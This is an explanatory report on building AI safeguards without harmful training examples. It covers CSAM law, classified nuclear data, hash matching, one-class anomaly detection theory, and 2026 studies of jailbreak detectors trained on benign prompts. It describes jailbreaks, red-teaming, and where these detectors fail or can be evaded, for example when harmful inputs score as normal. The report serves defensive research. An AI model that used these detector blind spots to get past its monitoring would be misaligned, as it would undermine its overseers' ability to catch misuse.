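# Defending AI models against harms for which no training examples may be collected

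## Why some harms come without training examples

A safeguard is a mechanism that stops people from using an AI model to do harm. Most safeguards are themselves built with machine learning. Developers gather many examples, label each one harmful or harmless, and adjust a model's parameters until its outputs match the labels, much as an email provider trains a spam filter. This method works only if developers can gather harmful examples. They mostly cannot do so for child sexual abuse material (CSAM), which is illegal to possess or create in most countries, including when made with AI. Developers face a similar problem with the design of nuclear weapons, parts of biology, and kinds of misuse that nobody has yet committed.

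### The defences and how to measure them

Developers rely on three defences: detection, refusal and tamper resistance. A detector is usually a separate model, called a classifier, that scores a user's request, an uploaded file or a model's answer. The operator sets a threshold and either blocks anything that scores above it or sends it to a human reviewer.

Refusal is when the main model itself declines a harmful request. Developers train this behaviour by fine-tuning, which means training a finished model further on a smaller, chosen dataset. They pair harmful requests with refusals, and harmless requests with useful answers so that the model does not decline everything. Testers then red-team the model by playing the attacker, and developers use the attacks that succeed in the next round of training.

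Tamper resistance is the degree to which a safeguard survives changes to a model's weights. It matters most for open-weight models, which anyone can download and alter, often with LoRA (low-rank adaptation), a form of fine-tuning that takes little compute and produces a small add-on file. A common way to build resistance also requires harmful data, because it rehearses the attack. Developers fine-tune a copy of the model on that data, see how the safeguard fails, and adjust the original so that the same fine-tuning has less effect.

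Two rates describe a detector at a given threshold. The detection rate (also called the true positive rate, or recall) is the share of harmful cases that it flags. The false alarm rate (or false positive rate) is the share of harmless cases that it flags. If a platform receives a million uploads a day, a hundred of them harmful, a detector with a detection rate of 90% and a false alarm rate of 1% will catch ninety of the harmful uploads and also flag about ten thousand harmless ones. Fewer than one in a hundred of the flagged uploads will be harmful.

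A third measure, AUROC, summarizes performance over all thresholds. It is the probability that the detector scores a random harmful case above a random harmless one; 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. A detector with a high AUROC can still perform badly at low false alarm rates. If 5% of harmless cases score above every harmful case and the other 95% score below every harmful case, the AUROC is 0.95, yet the detector catches no harmful cases at any threshold with a false alarm rate under 5%.

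A developer with only harmless examples can still measure a detector's false alarm rate, and so can set a threshold that flags, say, one harmless case in a thousand. But the developer cannot know the detection rate at that threshold until someone runs the detector on real harmful cases. A lack of harmful examples can therefore cause problems in training the defence, setting its threshold and testing it.

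### Four reasons the examples are missing

Criminal law bars developers from collecting CSAM as training examples. According to OpenAI's *Combating online child sexual exploitation & abuse* (2025), the US ban on possessing or creating it extends to red-teaming a model with it, "even simulated". Generating synthetic examples does not solve the problem. In *Direct disclosure has limited impact on AI-generated Child Sexual Abuse Material*, Pfefferkorn and Meinhardt contrast this material with other synthetic media, which do harm only once someone shares them. Ó Ciardha, Buckley and Portnoff's *AI Generated Child Sexual Abuse Material* (2025) lists harms including depicting children who had not been abused before, revictimising known survivors, and helping offenders groom and extort.

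One recent American ruling loosens the ban slightly. In *United States v. Anderegg* (2026), the Seventh Circuit, a federal appeals court, held that the government could not prosecute a man for possessing at home obscene images that a model had generated and that depicted no actual child. The judges followed older Supreme Court decisions, including one on private possession in the home, and said they were not free to change the limits those decisions set. The charges of production and distribution stand. The ruling therefore does little for developers, since a company that prompted its own model for such images would be producing them, and doing so outside a home. Calvert (2026), in *Modifying an Obscenity Law Exception Is a Must*, wants the Supreme Court to clarify the law, and Gullon-Scott (2026), in *Why A US Ruling On AI Child Abuse Images Would Not Survive In Britain*, argues that the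 same reasoning would fail under British law. In other countries, liability may extend beyond possession. *Criminal Liability of Generative Artificial Intelligence Providers* (2026), a study of German law, warns developers and researchers that merely providing a model can put them at legal risk for what its users generate.

Other training examples are unavailable because the knowledge they require is secret. The state holds it lawfully, but the developer has no clearance to see it. The National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), the US agency that manages the nuclear stockpile, spent a year red-teaming Anthropic's model Claude and drew up a list of indicators of worrying conversations, according to Axios' *Anthropic, DOE team up to spot dangerous nuclear chats* (2025). Anthropic then used example prompts from the agency to generate hundreds of synthetic test cases. On these, its classifier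 flagged 94.8% of the nuclear weapons queries with no false alarms, and 96.2% of all its labels were correct.

FedScoop's *Anthropic developing a new tool to detect concerning AI talk* reports that there were more than 300 prompts and that the agency checked the classifier's verdicts. If the percentages come from a set of about that size, roughly three quarters of the prompts were harmful and only about eighty were harmless. Zero false alarms in eighty prompts is compatible with a true false alarm rate of 3%, which would produce too many false alarms to handle in a service with millions of conversations. Anthropic has since put the classifier on live Claude traffic and reports that it seems to work well there. The state can also test against the real secrets. Axios' *Anthropic, feds test whether AI will share sensitive nuke info* (2024) reported that a 2024 presidential memorandum called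 on the Energy Department and other agencies to run AI safety tests in classified settings.

In parts of biology, collecting training examples may be legal but still a bad idea. Hazardous knowledge is scattered across many papers, and a dataset that gathered it and labelled the most useful steps would help anyone who stole it. A developer can keep a small set under tight security, perhaps enough to set a threshold and run a test, but decline to build the large set needed for training.

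Some harms have not happened yet, so there are no examples to train on. *Position: Preventing AI-Generated CSAM Necessitates New Approaches to AI Safety* (Kale, Portnoff and colleagues, 2026) reported that offenders did not yet appear to be using AI agents (models that carry out multi-step tasks by themselves) to exploit children, though other criminals were already using them. Most defences for agents are developed using examples of past misuse, such as AI-written malware, which researchers may lawfully write and study. A crime that has not happened provides no such examples, and companies may want evidence of it before they prioritise the problem.

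The consequences differ by stage:

| Why examples are missing | Training | Setting the threshold | Testing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Possession is a crime (CSAM) | Closed to developers, with narrow exceptions | False alarm rate measurable; detection rate only through an authorised partner | Detectors only through an authorised partner; in the US, only law enforcement may test whether a generator can produce the material |
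| The material is classified (nuclear design) | Closed on real material, open on synthetic prompts | Open on synthetic prompts | Open to a cleared agency |
| Gathering it creates a hazard (some biology) | Lawful, but a large set is itself dangerous | Open with a small, secured set | Open with a small, secured set |
| No instance exists yet | Closed to everyone | False alarm rate only | Closed until the first cases appear; invented cases only |

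### Who may hold, train on or generate CSAM

The paper by Kale and colleagues is the fullest statement of the problem for CSAM. Its authors work at Carnegie Mellon University and at Thorn, a nonprofit that builds tools for detecting child sexual abuse online, and they presented it at ICML, a leading machine-learning conference. They set out who may do what, mainly from the standpoint of US law:

| | General public | AI developers and providers | Reporting hotlines | Law enforcement |
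|---|---|---|---|---|
| Access CSAM | No | No, with exceptions | Yes | Yes |
| Access hashes | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Train on CSAM | No | No, with exceptions | Yes | Yes |
| Generate CSAM | No | No | No | Yes |

The hotlines, which receive and process reports, include the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children (NCMEC) in the United States and the Internet Watch Foundation (IWF) in Britain. The footnoted exceptions for developers are narrow. In certain cases a company may extract embeddings (lists of numbers that a neural network computes to summarise an image) from CSAM that it detects on its own platform, and train a detector on them. Anything more direct requires a partnership with a hotline or the police.

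Developers know the models best but are allowed to do the least. Law enforcement is allowed to do everything in the table but, as Kale and colleagues note, may lack the budget or expertise. Hotlines can give outside institutions secure, limited access for building detectors, but they are not allowed to check whether an image generator can produce the material.

The U.S. Congress' *Revising Existing Procedures On Reporting via Technology Act* (2024) requires providers to preserve the contents of a report to NCMEC for a year instead of ninety days, and allows them to keep the contents longer to reduce or prevent online child exploitation. The act does not mention training a classifier. It shields NCMEC's contracted vendors from most liability, provided that they encrypt the material, give as few employees as possible access to it, and undergo a yearly security audit.

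Even a lawful partnership is slow. *How Congress Could Stifle The Onslaught of AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse Material* (Mithani, 2025) reports that when one of Thorn's models performs badly, Thorn's engineers cannot look at the images it got wrong and must wait for feedback from a partner with authority to store and review them. Testers also have no federal protection. Arkansas exempts adversarial testing from its possession law, but a state exemption does not protect testers from federal charges. Britain has moved to create a defence for authorised testers. Drawing on interviews with 52 people, including platform staff and police, the Stanford Cyber Policy Center's *New Report on AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse Material* concludes that legal risk is holding back red-teaming at mainstream AI companies.

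Kale and colleagues' main conclusion is that standard safety methods depend on data and ways of testing that nobody working on this problem can count on having. They list fifteen open problems and tie nine of them to missing data and ten to restrictions on evaluation. Training a model to refuse requires harmful prompts similar to the ones it will meet. Methods that resist harmful fine-tuning often require access to the task they are meant to block. Organisations that can legally access CSAM and build a detector have no public benchmark for comparing it with others. They also argue that CSAM differs from other restricted data. People with clearance can see classified files, and although medical records are private, there is no ban on testing with them or generating artificial ones.

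This position paper offers little original evidence. It reports a small experiment on combining concepts and a review of the public documentation for fourteen popular image and video generators. Nine had a model card, the document in which developers describe a model and its risks, and only the cards for OpenAI's two Sora models discussed CSAM. As the paper cautions, these findings are weak evidence of which safeguards exist. Its argument rests on the access rules, which are a matter of law.

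Kale and colleagues also take up an opposing view, that child safety needs no new methods, only the existing ones applied more strongly and consistently. Careful choice of training data, content filters, adversarial testing and monitoring after release are the same tools that developers use against disinformation or extremist content. There is a good deal in this. In 2023 the Stanford Internet Observatory, working with child-protection charities, found more than 3,200 images of suspected CSAM in LAION, an index of online images that developers had used to train leading image generators, as O'Brien and Hadero reported for the Associated Press. Screening for known material was possible before that, and more diligence would have kept some of those images out. (Developers who do screen run a legal risk of their own, which is why Senator Cornyn's PROACTIV AI Data Act would limit the liability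 of companies whose web crawlers pick up CSAM by accident.)

One reply is that the legal and ethical limits add hurdles that sometimes call for entirely new techniques. "Sometimes" seems right, because diligence helps only where a method can run without the harmful example. Changing the law would help with testing, and Riana Pfefferkorn of Stanford HAI called in January 2026 for immediate congressional hearings on a legal safe harbour. But a safe harbour would not declassify a weapon design or provide examples of a crime that nobody has committed.

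### Hash matching, and why it stops at known material

Hash matching is an established tool against CSAM that works despite the ban on holding it. A hash is a short string of digits that a program computes from a file as a fingerprint. With a cryptographic hash, changing a single pixel gives an entirely different string, so a match means an identical file. A perceptual hash depends on how the picture looks, so a resized or recompressed copy still gives nearly the same string. A hotline hashes images that its analysts have confirmed as abuse and shares the list with platforms, which hash each upload and look for a match.

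*18 U.S.C. § 2258C*, as published by Counsel Stack, allows NCMEC to give providers hash values and other identifiers, but not the images themselves. Providers can use these identifiers to recognise an image without having been given a copy.

A hash can match only the picture it was made from, or a close copy. New images are not on any hash list, and image generators produce them on demand. IWF analysts judged 8,029 AI-generated images and videos from 2025 to show realistic abuse, according to the IWF's *AI CSAM Report 2026* (2026), and the IWF found more AI-generated images in the first half of 2026 than in the whole of 2025. Image hashes also can't be used to assess a typed request or to find out what a model can draw. A hash keeps too little of the picture to train a classifier to recognise new ones, which is why the exception for embeddings matters. OpenAI therefore uses hash matching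 for known material and a classifier from Thorn for material that may be new. Thorn could build that classifier because, unlike most developers, it has partners with lawful access to abuse material.

### What can stand in for the missing examples

A developer without harmful examples has to train on something else. The options range from data that contain no information about the harm to a text that names it.

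The most basic option is benign-only training, in which a detector learns what is normal from harmless data and flags anything that doesn't fit. This breaks no law and could in principle catch a harm that nobody foresaw. However, unusual material isn't necessarily harmful, and harmful material isn't necessarily unusual. The detector may flag a chemist's odd but innocent question and miss a dangerous one asked in everyday words.

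Developers may lawfully hold plenty of examples of other harms, such as malware, fraud attempts and abusive text. A model trained on these might recognise a harm missing from the set, depending on what the harms have in common.

Proxies are closer to the target. A proxy concept is a lawful concept that stands in for the forbidden one, such as "child wearing glasses" for CSAM. Kale and colleagues used blonde hair and eyeglasses as proxy concepts. A proxy task is a lawful detection task, such as estimating a person's age, whose result counts as evidence of the forbidden content. Conclusions drawn from either kind of proxy are only as reliable as its resemblance to the forbidden content, and checking that resemblance requires the forbidden content itself.

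The specification is at the top. It is a written description of what counts as the harm and what does not, and the NNSA's list of indicators comes close to one. Because a specification describes the harm itself, nobody has to guess what the harm resembles. A language model can apply it directly or use it to write artificial training cases. However, a specification is limited by its writer's knowledge. Kale and colleagues warn that guidelines, like the prompts that red-teamers invent, may not reflect what offenders do.

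## One-class detection, which learns only what is normal

One-class detection is the main technique for training on benign examples alone. It suits machine monitoring, where there are many records of normal operation but few of breakdowns.

The developer has a sample x₁, …, xₙ from a distribution P of harmless inputs and must choose a region C of the input space. The detector passes inputs inside C and flags all others. The false alarm rate is the probability that an input from P falls outside C. The detection rate is the same probability for an input from Q, the distribution of harmful inputs, from which the developer has no sample.

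In two-class classification, the developer has samples from both classes and can put the boundary where they meet. With one class, "only one side of the boundary is supported" (Tax and Duin, 2001), so it is hard to decide how tightly the boundary should fit in each direction. Clustering also works without labels, but it groups similar items without identifying which groups are acceptable. There may also be no harmful cluster to find, because anomalies need not resemble one another (*Deep Semi-Supervised Anomaly Detection*, 2019).

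### The smallest region that holds the benign data

Suppose the developer wants the region C to hold 99% of benign inputs. Infinitely many regions meet that requirement. If the inputs follow a bell curve, for example, the developer could leave out 1% from the right tail, 0.5% from each tail, or a thin slice containing 1% from the middle. The usual choice is the region with the smallest volume.

That region is a density level set, meaning it contains every point where the benign density p is above some value λ. If C holds 99% of the probability but includes a patch where p is lower than in some patch outside, we can remove the low-density patch and add just enough of the high-density one to restore the lost probability. The added part takes up less volume than the removed part because its density is higher, so C shrinks and still holds 99%. No such swap is possible in the smallest region,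 so no point inside it has a lower density than a point outside, and λ is the dividing value.

Preferring a small volume for C amounts to guessing that harmful inputs are spread evenly across the whole space. The benign data provide no evidence for this. If harmful inputs were spread evenly, the detection rate would equal the share of the volume outside C, so the smallest C would catch the most.

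### Three ways to fit the region

Estimating a density in many dimensions is difficult, so the classical methods fit the boundary directly. Schölkopf and colleagues (2001), in *Estimating the Support of a High-Dimensional Distribution*, introduced the one-class support vector machine. It maps each input x to a feature vector φ(x) and finds a flat surface that separates the benign vectors from the origin by as wide a margin as possible:

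minimise ½‖w‖² − ρ + (1/νn) Σ ξᵢ

subject to ⟨w, φ(xᵢ)⟩ ≥ ρ − ξᵢ and ξᵢ ≥ 0

Here w gives the direction of the surface and ρ its offset from the origin, which stands in for the missing second class. The detector flags x when ⟨w, φ(x)⟩ is below ρ. Each slack variable ξᵢ measures how far a training example falls on the wrong side of the surface, and ν, a number between 0 and 1, sets the penalty for this.

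Tax and Duin (2004), in *Support Vector Data Description*, use a sphere instead. Their method, SVDD, looks for the centre c and radius R of the smallest sphere that encloses most of the benign vectors:

minimise R² + (1/νn) Σ ξᵢ

subject to ‖φ(xᵢ) − c‖² ≤ R² + ξᵢ and ξᵢ ≥ 0

In both methods, ν is an upper limit on the share of training examples left outside the region, so a developer who wants the region to contain at least 99% of them sets ν to 0.01. The two methods are equivalent with the widely used Gaussian kernel, which treats two inputs as less similar the further apart they are. As the sample grows, the region they learn approaches a density level set.

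Both depend on features that someone has engineered by hand, and their computing cost grows at least with the square of the number of examples. Ruff, Vandermeulen and colleagues (2018), in *Deep One-Class Classification*, therefore let a neural network learn the features. The simpler version of their method, Deep SVDD, adjusts the network's weights W to pull every benign example towards a fixed centre:

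minimise (1/n) Σ ‖φ(xᵢ; W) − c‖² + a penalty on large weights

A new input's score is its squared distance from the centre, c. The network can meet the training objective trivially by outputting c for every input, but then every input scores zero, whether or not it is benign. Ruff and colleagues proved that this collapse is an optimal solution if training can move the centre or if the network has bias terms (constants added inside a layer), and that bounded activation functions can also cause it. To prevent it, they fix the centre before training, at the network's average output on some of the data, and leave out bias terms and bounded activation functions.

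Training on a second class would prevent the collapse, because a network that gave every input the same output would misclassify all of one class. With only benign data, training pushes the network to discard whatever varies among benign examples. Even if the network does not collapse completely, it may discard the feature that would have revealed a harmful example.

Ruff and colleagues tested the method by training on one category of a labelled image collection and treating the other nine as anomalies. On MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, the AUROC ranged from 0.885 to 0.997 depending on the digit. On CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs of animals and vehicles, it ranged from 0.508 to 0.759, and the lowest, for birds, is barely better than chance. Older methods beat the deep ones on three of the ten photograph categories. The gap between the two datasets plausibly arises because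 digits differ in shape, whereas photographs of a bird and an aeroplane may share a blue background and differ mainly in what they show. Most of the harms in this report are closer to the photographs than to the digits.

### What the threshold guarantees

Suppose a detector's scores for benign inputs follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. A threshold of 2.33 gives a false alarm rate of 1%. Suppose too that harmful scores have the same spread, around a mean that the developer does not know. The detection rate then depends entirely on that mean:

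| Mean of harmful scores | Detection rate | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 75% | 0.98 |
| 1 | 9% | 0.76 |
| 0 | 1% | 0.50 |
| −1 | 0.04% | 0.24 |

If 100 of a platform's million daily uploads are harmful, as in the earlier calculation, the detector will catch 75 of them in the first row, nine in the second, one in the third and usually none in the last. In every row, it will also raise about 10,000 false alarms a day.

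Benign data cannot show which row the developer is in, because benign scores have the same distribution in all four rows. Ten thousand benign scores are enough to establish that the false alarm rate is within about 0.2 percentage points of 1%. Ten million would make that estimate more precise, but the detection rate could still be anywhere between almost nothing and 75%.

One-class detection therefore relies on the unstated assumption that harm is rare or distant in the chosen features. In the notation above, Q must put most of its probability where p is low. There is often a physical reason to expect this of a failing machine, since a worn bearing vibrates differently from a sound one, but people who misuse an AI service may try to look ordinary.

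### Foreign images that score as more normal than the training data

Harmful inputs can score as more normal than benign ones, as in the last row of the table. Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2018) found the same pattern with harmless images in *Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?* They tested generative models that learn a density over images and so seem ideal for finding level sets. One of these models, Glow, computes the density of any image exactly.

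A Glow model trained on CIFAR-10 assigned higher likelihood, on average, to photographs of house numbers from the SVHN dataset than to unseen CIFAR-10 photographs. Likelihood is the density a model assigns to an image, reported here in bits per dimension, where a lower figure means a more likely image. The unseen CIFAR-10 photographs averaged 3.46 and the house numbers 2.39. Each image consists of 3,072 numbers, so the difference is about 3,300 bits per image. A detector with its threshold set to flag the least likely 1% of CIFAR-10 photographs would let nearly all the house numbers through.

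The same result appeared with other collections and other models. A Glow trained on pictures of clothing gave higher likelihood to handwritten digits, and one trained on celebrity faces gave higher likelihood to house numbers. Two other kinds of generative model, PixelCNNs and variational autoencoders, behaved the same way. Averaging five separately trained Glow models made almost no difference, and stopping training early would not have helped, because the gap was present throughout training. However, a model trained on house numbers did not give higher likelihood to CIFAR-10, so the effect did not occur in both directions.

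Nalisnick and colleagues attribute the asymmetry to differences in how much the pixel values vary. The two collections have roughly the same average pixel values, but the house numbers vary less, so SVHN "sits inside of" CIFAR-10. In a simple case, benign data follow a standard normal distribution in D dimensions, and foreign data have the same mean but a smaller variance s². The foreign data then lie closer to the peak, and their average log density is higher by D(1 − s²)/2. With thousands of dimensions, a slight difference in variance produces an enormous difference in density. As predicted, likelihood also rose when the researchers reduced the variance by making images greyer. Their formal analysis is approximate and covers only a restricted type of Glow, so it explains the direction of the effect better than its size.

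The experiment shows that the premise can fail badly for collections that anyone could tell apart at a glance. None of these collections contained harmful material, so the experiment doesn't show how often the premise fails for such material.

### Density rankings change with the coordinates

One might hope that better density models would solve the problem. Le Lan and Dinh (2020), in *Perfect Density Models Cannot Guarantee Anomaly Detection*, argue that a flawless one would not, because density depends on how one chooses to write the data down. When an invertible function f re-expresses x as f(x), the density becomes

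p_new(f(x)) = p(x) / |det J(x)|

where J(x) is the matrix of derivatives of f, and its determinant measures how much f stretches space around x. Stretching lowers the density and squeezing raises it, although no information is gained or lost.

A detector that flags low-density inputs can flag different ones depending on how it measures them, even when its density estimates are exact. Suppose the sides of a collection of squares are uniformly distributed between 0 and 1. If the detector records the side, all squares have equal density and none stands out. If it records the area, the density falls as squares get larger, and the least dense 1% are those with sides above 0.99. If it records the logarithm of the side, the density falls as squares get smaller, and the least dense 1% are those with sides below 0.01.

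Le Lan and Dinh prove that, under mild conditions, an invertible change of coordinates can give every point any chosen density, provided that the chosen values vary continuously and stay above some positive minimum. In two or more dimensions, a change of coordinates can even swap the densities of a normal point and an anomalous one while leaving the overall distribution unchanged. So making the data follow a familiar distribution, as many generative models do, does not determine which points are anomalous.

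They also give an example using ordinary colour values. Almost all the pixels in an image are shades of black, a few are white, and even fewer are one particular dark grey. The white pixels look unusual, but they occupy such a narrow range of values that their density equals that of the black ones. A density detector therefore accepts the white pixels and flags the grey ones.

The argument rests on Le Lan and Dinh's explicit principle that, with unlimited data and a perfect model, the verdict on an object should not depend on how it is encoded. Its main point is that the choice of coordinates carries an assumption about what counts as anomalous. One can accept this point and the mathematics but still resist the conclusion, because developers do not choose coordinates to defeat their own detectors, and the existence of bad coordinates does not mean that a given set is bad. The theorems cover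 continuous data, but text raises a similar difficulty because the probability of a sentence also depends on arbitrary choices, such as how a system splits words into units.

### Typicality tests, density ratios and better features

One of several proposed repairs is a typicality test, which flags inputs whose likelihood is unusually high or low. A standard normal distribution in D dimensions is densest at its centre, but when D is large, almost every sample falls near a sphere of radius √D around it. In 3,072 dimensions, the log density at the centre is about 39 standard deviations above that of a typical sample, so a point there is very suspicious even though it has the highest density.

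A test that flags inputs whose log density is far from the average can catch images from outside the benign distribution whose density is far too high. It misses harmful inputs whose density falls in the ordinary range. Le Lan and Dinh show that it also depends on the coordinates used to represent the inputs. In some coordinates the benign distribution is uniform, so every input has exactly the average log density and the test flags nothing.

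Density ratios avoid the coordinate problem. The detector divides the benign density by a second, "background" density. A change of coordinates rescales both by the same factor, so the ratio stays the same. But someone has to choose the background, which amounts to guessing how anomalies are distributed. Plain density scoring is the special case in which the background is uniform.

How well one-class detection works depends on which foreign data it encounters. *Out-of-distribution Detection via Frequency-regularized Generative Models* (2022) compared several scores for a model trained on Fashion-MNIST, a collection of clothing images. Plain likelihood had an AUROC of 0.165 on handwritten digits and 1.000 on LSUN, a set of scene photographs. Correcting for each image's complexity raised the AUROC on digits to 0.932 but lowered it on LSUN to 0.508. The paper's own method did well, averaging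 0.976 over eight foreign collections, but measuring this required examples from those collections. In *Robust Out-of-Distribution Detection on Deep Probabilistic Generative Models* (2021), the AUROC of one ratio method fell from 0.995 to 0.312 as the researchers brightened the same house-number images.

Researchers also disagree about what needs repairing. *Deep Generative Models Strike Back!* (2019) attributes the problem to optimisation and architecture. It reports that some more flexible models show the problem less severely, and that an ordinary multivariate normal distribution is highly competitive with modern generative models. *The Signal in the Noise* (2026) lists three proposed explanations: the geometry of typical sets, errors in estimating the density, and the dominance of low-level image features over content. In August 2026, *A Probabilistic Circuit-Induced Pseudo-Metric for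 Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2026) still treated the likelihood problem as unresolved and objected that the usual corrections reduce everything a model has learned to one or a few numbers.

The most promising way to improve one-class detection is to change the features it uses. If a network trained on a wide range of material represents an image by its content, distance in those features may track differences that matter to people, which makes it more plausible that harmful images will lie far from normal ones. But *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (2025) argues that feature-based detectors wrongly equate being far away in feature space with coming from a different distribution, and that larger models and datasets do not fix this. Features can also work well for one harm and be useless for another. A developer who chooses features to make a particular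 harm stand out is relying on knowledge of that harm, and needs harmful examples to check that the features work.

### Unusual is not the same as harmful

Ruff and colleagues found that a detector trained only on normal examples can also flag inputs that are unusual but harmless. They trained Deep SVDD on 780 pictures of stop signs, then tested whether it could pick out 20 that an attack algorithm had altered to fool a classifier, mixed in with 270 normal ones. The AUROC was 0.80. The pictures it scored as most anomalous included altered signs, but also genuine signs photographed from an odd angle and badly cropped.

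A public service constantly receives inputs like the badly cropped sign. Users take up new topics, languages and image styles, and a detector fitted to last year's traffic will flag them. The 1% false alarm rate holds only for inputs from the same distribution as the benign sample. In *Local Sparsity Enables Unsupervised LLM Safety Detection*, Chen, Kur and colleagues (2026) tested detection on language models' internal activations and measured false alarm rates between 12% and 92% on kinds of harmless text missing from the training set, before a correction that used some unsafe examples.

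An operator can reduce these alarms by adding the new harmless material to the benign sample and refitting. But each addition enlarges the region C, so any harmful inputs that resemble the new material will pass. Without harmful examples, the operator can measure the drop in false alarms but not the change in the detection rate.

### When the benign data contain harm

So far we have assumed that the benign sample is clean, but large collections seldom are. LAION, an index of online images, was supposed to contain ordinary web material, but researchers found suspected CSAM in it. Contamination damages a one-class detector in two ways.

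Harmful examples in the supposedly benign sample raise the threshold. In the earlier example, with harmful scores centred at 3, suppose that 1% of the sample is harmful and the developer sets the threshold to flag 1% of the sample. The threshold rises from 2.33 to about 2.67, and the detection rate falls from 75% to 63%. If 5% of the sample is harmful, the threshold rises to about 3.85 and the detection rate falls to 20%. The developer sees the expected 1% of the sample flagged in each case, so the flag rate doesn't reveal the problem.

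Harmful examples in the training data can also teach the detector that harm is normal. If they are near-copies of one another, they fill a tiny volume, so even a few can have a high density, like the white pixels in Le Lan and Dinh's image. A flexible model will put them inside the level set. Allowing some training examples to fall outside the boundary helps only to a limited extent. In the support vector methods and soft-boundary Deep SVDD, ν caps the share left outside, so if more than that share of the training data is harmful, some harmful examples must end up inside.

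Hash matching can remove known CSAM images from the sample before training, but finding new ones requires either a person authorized to view them or a detector that already works. Deleting the most anomalous examples and refitting removes harmful examples only if they were already far from the rest.

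## Language-model detectors trained on benign prompts

A jailbreak is a prompt meant to make a model break its rules. Many jailbreaks wrap a request in text that ordinary users never write, so one-class detection should be easier for prompts than for photographs. Three research groups tested this idea in 2026. Their detectors caught many jailbreaks but raised too many false alarms for a large service, and two of the three relied on harmful data more than their descriptions suggest.

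### What the detectors measure

A language model passes a prompt through a stack of layers. At each layer, it represents every token (a word or piece of a word) as a long list of numbers called an activation. The last token's activation is a rough summary of the whole prompt.

*Defending Jailbreak Attacks on Large Language Models via Manifold Trajectory Kinetics* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) compares that summary with a reference bank of 800 benign and 800 malicious prompts. At each layer, the method ranks all 1,600 by distance from the new prompt and averages the ranks of the ten nearest benign ones. If the ten nearest prompts are all benign, the average is 5.5, the lowest possible. If forty malicious prompts are nearer than any benign one, the average is at least 45.5. The averages for all the layers form the prompt's trajectory.

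Benign prompts tend to have low ranks throughout the layers. Jailbreaks tend to sit among the malicious prompts in the middle layers and move towards the benign ones in the deeper layers. The method, Manifold Trajectory Kinetics (MTK), uses an isolation forest, a standard outlier detector, which is trained on the benign trajectories and flags those that differ.

Chen and colleagues use the activation from a single layer at the end of the model's response. A sparse autoencoder, a small extra network, converts this activation into 16,384 features, only a few of which are active. They group about 206,000 safe responses into 50 to 200 clusters and keep the 25 to 400 features that are most often active in safe data. A new response's score is its distance from the nearest cluster centre, measured on those features. A second version learns separate features for each cluster and scores a response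 by how badly they reconstruct its activation.

Ganguly, Sankar and colleagues (2026), in *Trust The Typical*, use three separate embedding models instead of the protected model's activations. An embedding model turns a text into numbers that reflect its meaning. The researchers run all three on about 40,000 harmless prompts from public instruction datasets. For each embedding model, four measures describe how a new prompt's neighbourhood overlaps with those of the harmless prompts. A one-class support vector machine or a mixture of bell curves, fitted to harmless data, turns the measures into a score.

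### How much they catch

Zhang and colleagues tested MTK on four open-weight models with 7 to 8 billion parameters and ten kinds of jailbreak. The AUROC averaged 0.94, and the lowest of the forty results was 0.84. For one widely used attack, which optimises the prompt automatically, they also report the detection rate at several false alarm rates:

| False alarm rate | 0.1% | 1% | 2.5% | 5% | 10% |
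|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detection rate | 19% | 74% | 90% | 93% | 95% |

Suppose a service receives a million prompts a day, including a hundred jailbreaks of this kind. At a false alarm rate of 5%, MTK would catch 93 of the jailbreaks and raise about 50,000 false alarms. At 0.1%, it would catch 19 and raise about 1,000. The 19 is a rough estimate because each test used only 500 benign prompts, and 0.1% of 500 is half a prompt.

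At a false alarm rate of 5%, the two versions of Chen and colleagues' detector caught between 26% and 72% of unsafe cases on five models with at least 8 billion parameters. A simple classifier trained on the same kind of features, but with unsafe examples, caught more than 90% on all five. Much of this difference does not show up in AUROC. On Llama 3 8B, the first version's AUROC was 0.94 and the classifier's was 0.97, but their detection rates were 46% and 91%.

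The elaborate features also improve little on older statistical methods. A single bell curve fitted to the raw activations averaged 0.89 on the five larger models, compared with 0.90 and 0.91 for the two new versions. Deep SVDD, the neural method from the previous section, ranged from 0.39 to 0.67.

Ganguly and colleagues set the detection rate at 95% and report the false alarms that result. These are the figures for the version with the support vector machine:

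| Harmful test set | AUROC | False alarm rate at 95% detection |
|---|---|---|
| OffensEval (offensive posts) | 0.99 | 2% |
| AdvBench (direct harmful requests) | 0.96 | 17% |
| JailbreakBench | 0.86 | 45% |
| HarmBench | 0.81 | 59% |
| MaliciousInstruct | 0.76 | 68% |
| BeaverTails (requests for harmful content) | 0.61 | 88% |

A developer with only benign data could not set the threshold this way.

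### Where harmful data got in

MTK's training included no jailbreaks, but it depends on the 800 malicious prompts. Without them, the ten nearest benign prompts would always hold ranks one to ten, so every prompt would have an average rank of 5.5 at every layer and the detector could not tell prompts apart. The outlier detector is trained only on benign trajectories, but those trajectories describe where benign prompts lie relative to malicious ones.

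A hundred of those malicious prompts came from AdvBench, which Zhang and colleagues also used to build all their test jailbreaks, although they describe the bank and the test data as coming from different datasets. The overlap probably doesn't explain the results. With malicious prompts from another collection, SafeRLHF, the AUROC on Llama 2 ranged from 0.82 to 0.93, depending on the benign prompts, compared with 0.88 to 0.89 with AdvBench.

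For models that also accept images, Zhang and colleagues added 300 malicious text-image pairs to the bank, using an image generator to make the images from harmful prompts. No developer could lawfully do that for CSAM. Developers could fill the bank with examples of other harms, but would then need evidence that detection carries over to CSAM.

Chen and colleagues train their detector on safe data, but some of those data exist only because somebody first gathered harmful material. They include the harmless parts of BeaverTails and of ToxiGen, a collection of hateful and harmless statements. To separate out those parts, people had to label the rest as harmful. The data also include the model's correct refusals of HarmBench attacks, which a developer can collect only by running the attacks and checking which ones failed.

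Chen and colleagues also relied on harmful examples to choose the number of clusters and features, because they selected these settings by AUROC, which can't be calculated without harmful examples. In a test with 100 clusters, raising the number of features from 50 to 200 increased the AUROC from 0.38 to 0.92 on Qwen3 8B but lowered it from 0.88 to 0.75 on GPT-oss 20B.

Performance also depends on the layer used. Chen and colleagues chose the layer by a rule of thumb, without tuning on harmful cases. On Llama 3 8B, the rule selected layer 25, where the AUROC on jailbreaks was 0.96, compared with 0.80 at layer 24. On Gemma 4 26B, the selected layer gave 0.83, though an earlier layer would have given 0.96. MTK avoids this choice by using every layer, but its results vary with the outlier detector. Over three attacks on Llama 2, the isolation forest averaged 0.94 and a method based on principal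 components averaged 0.81.

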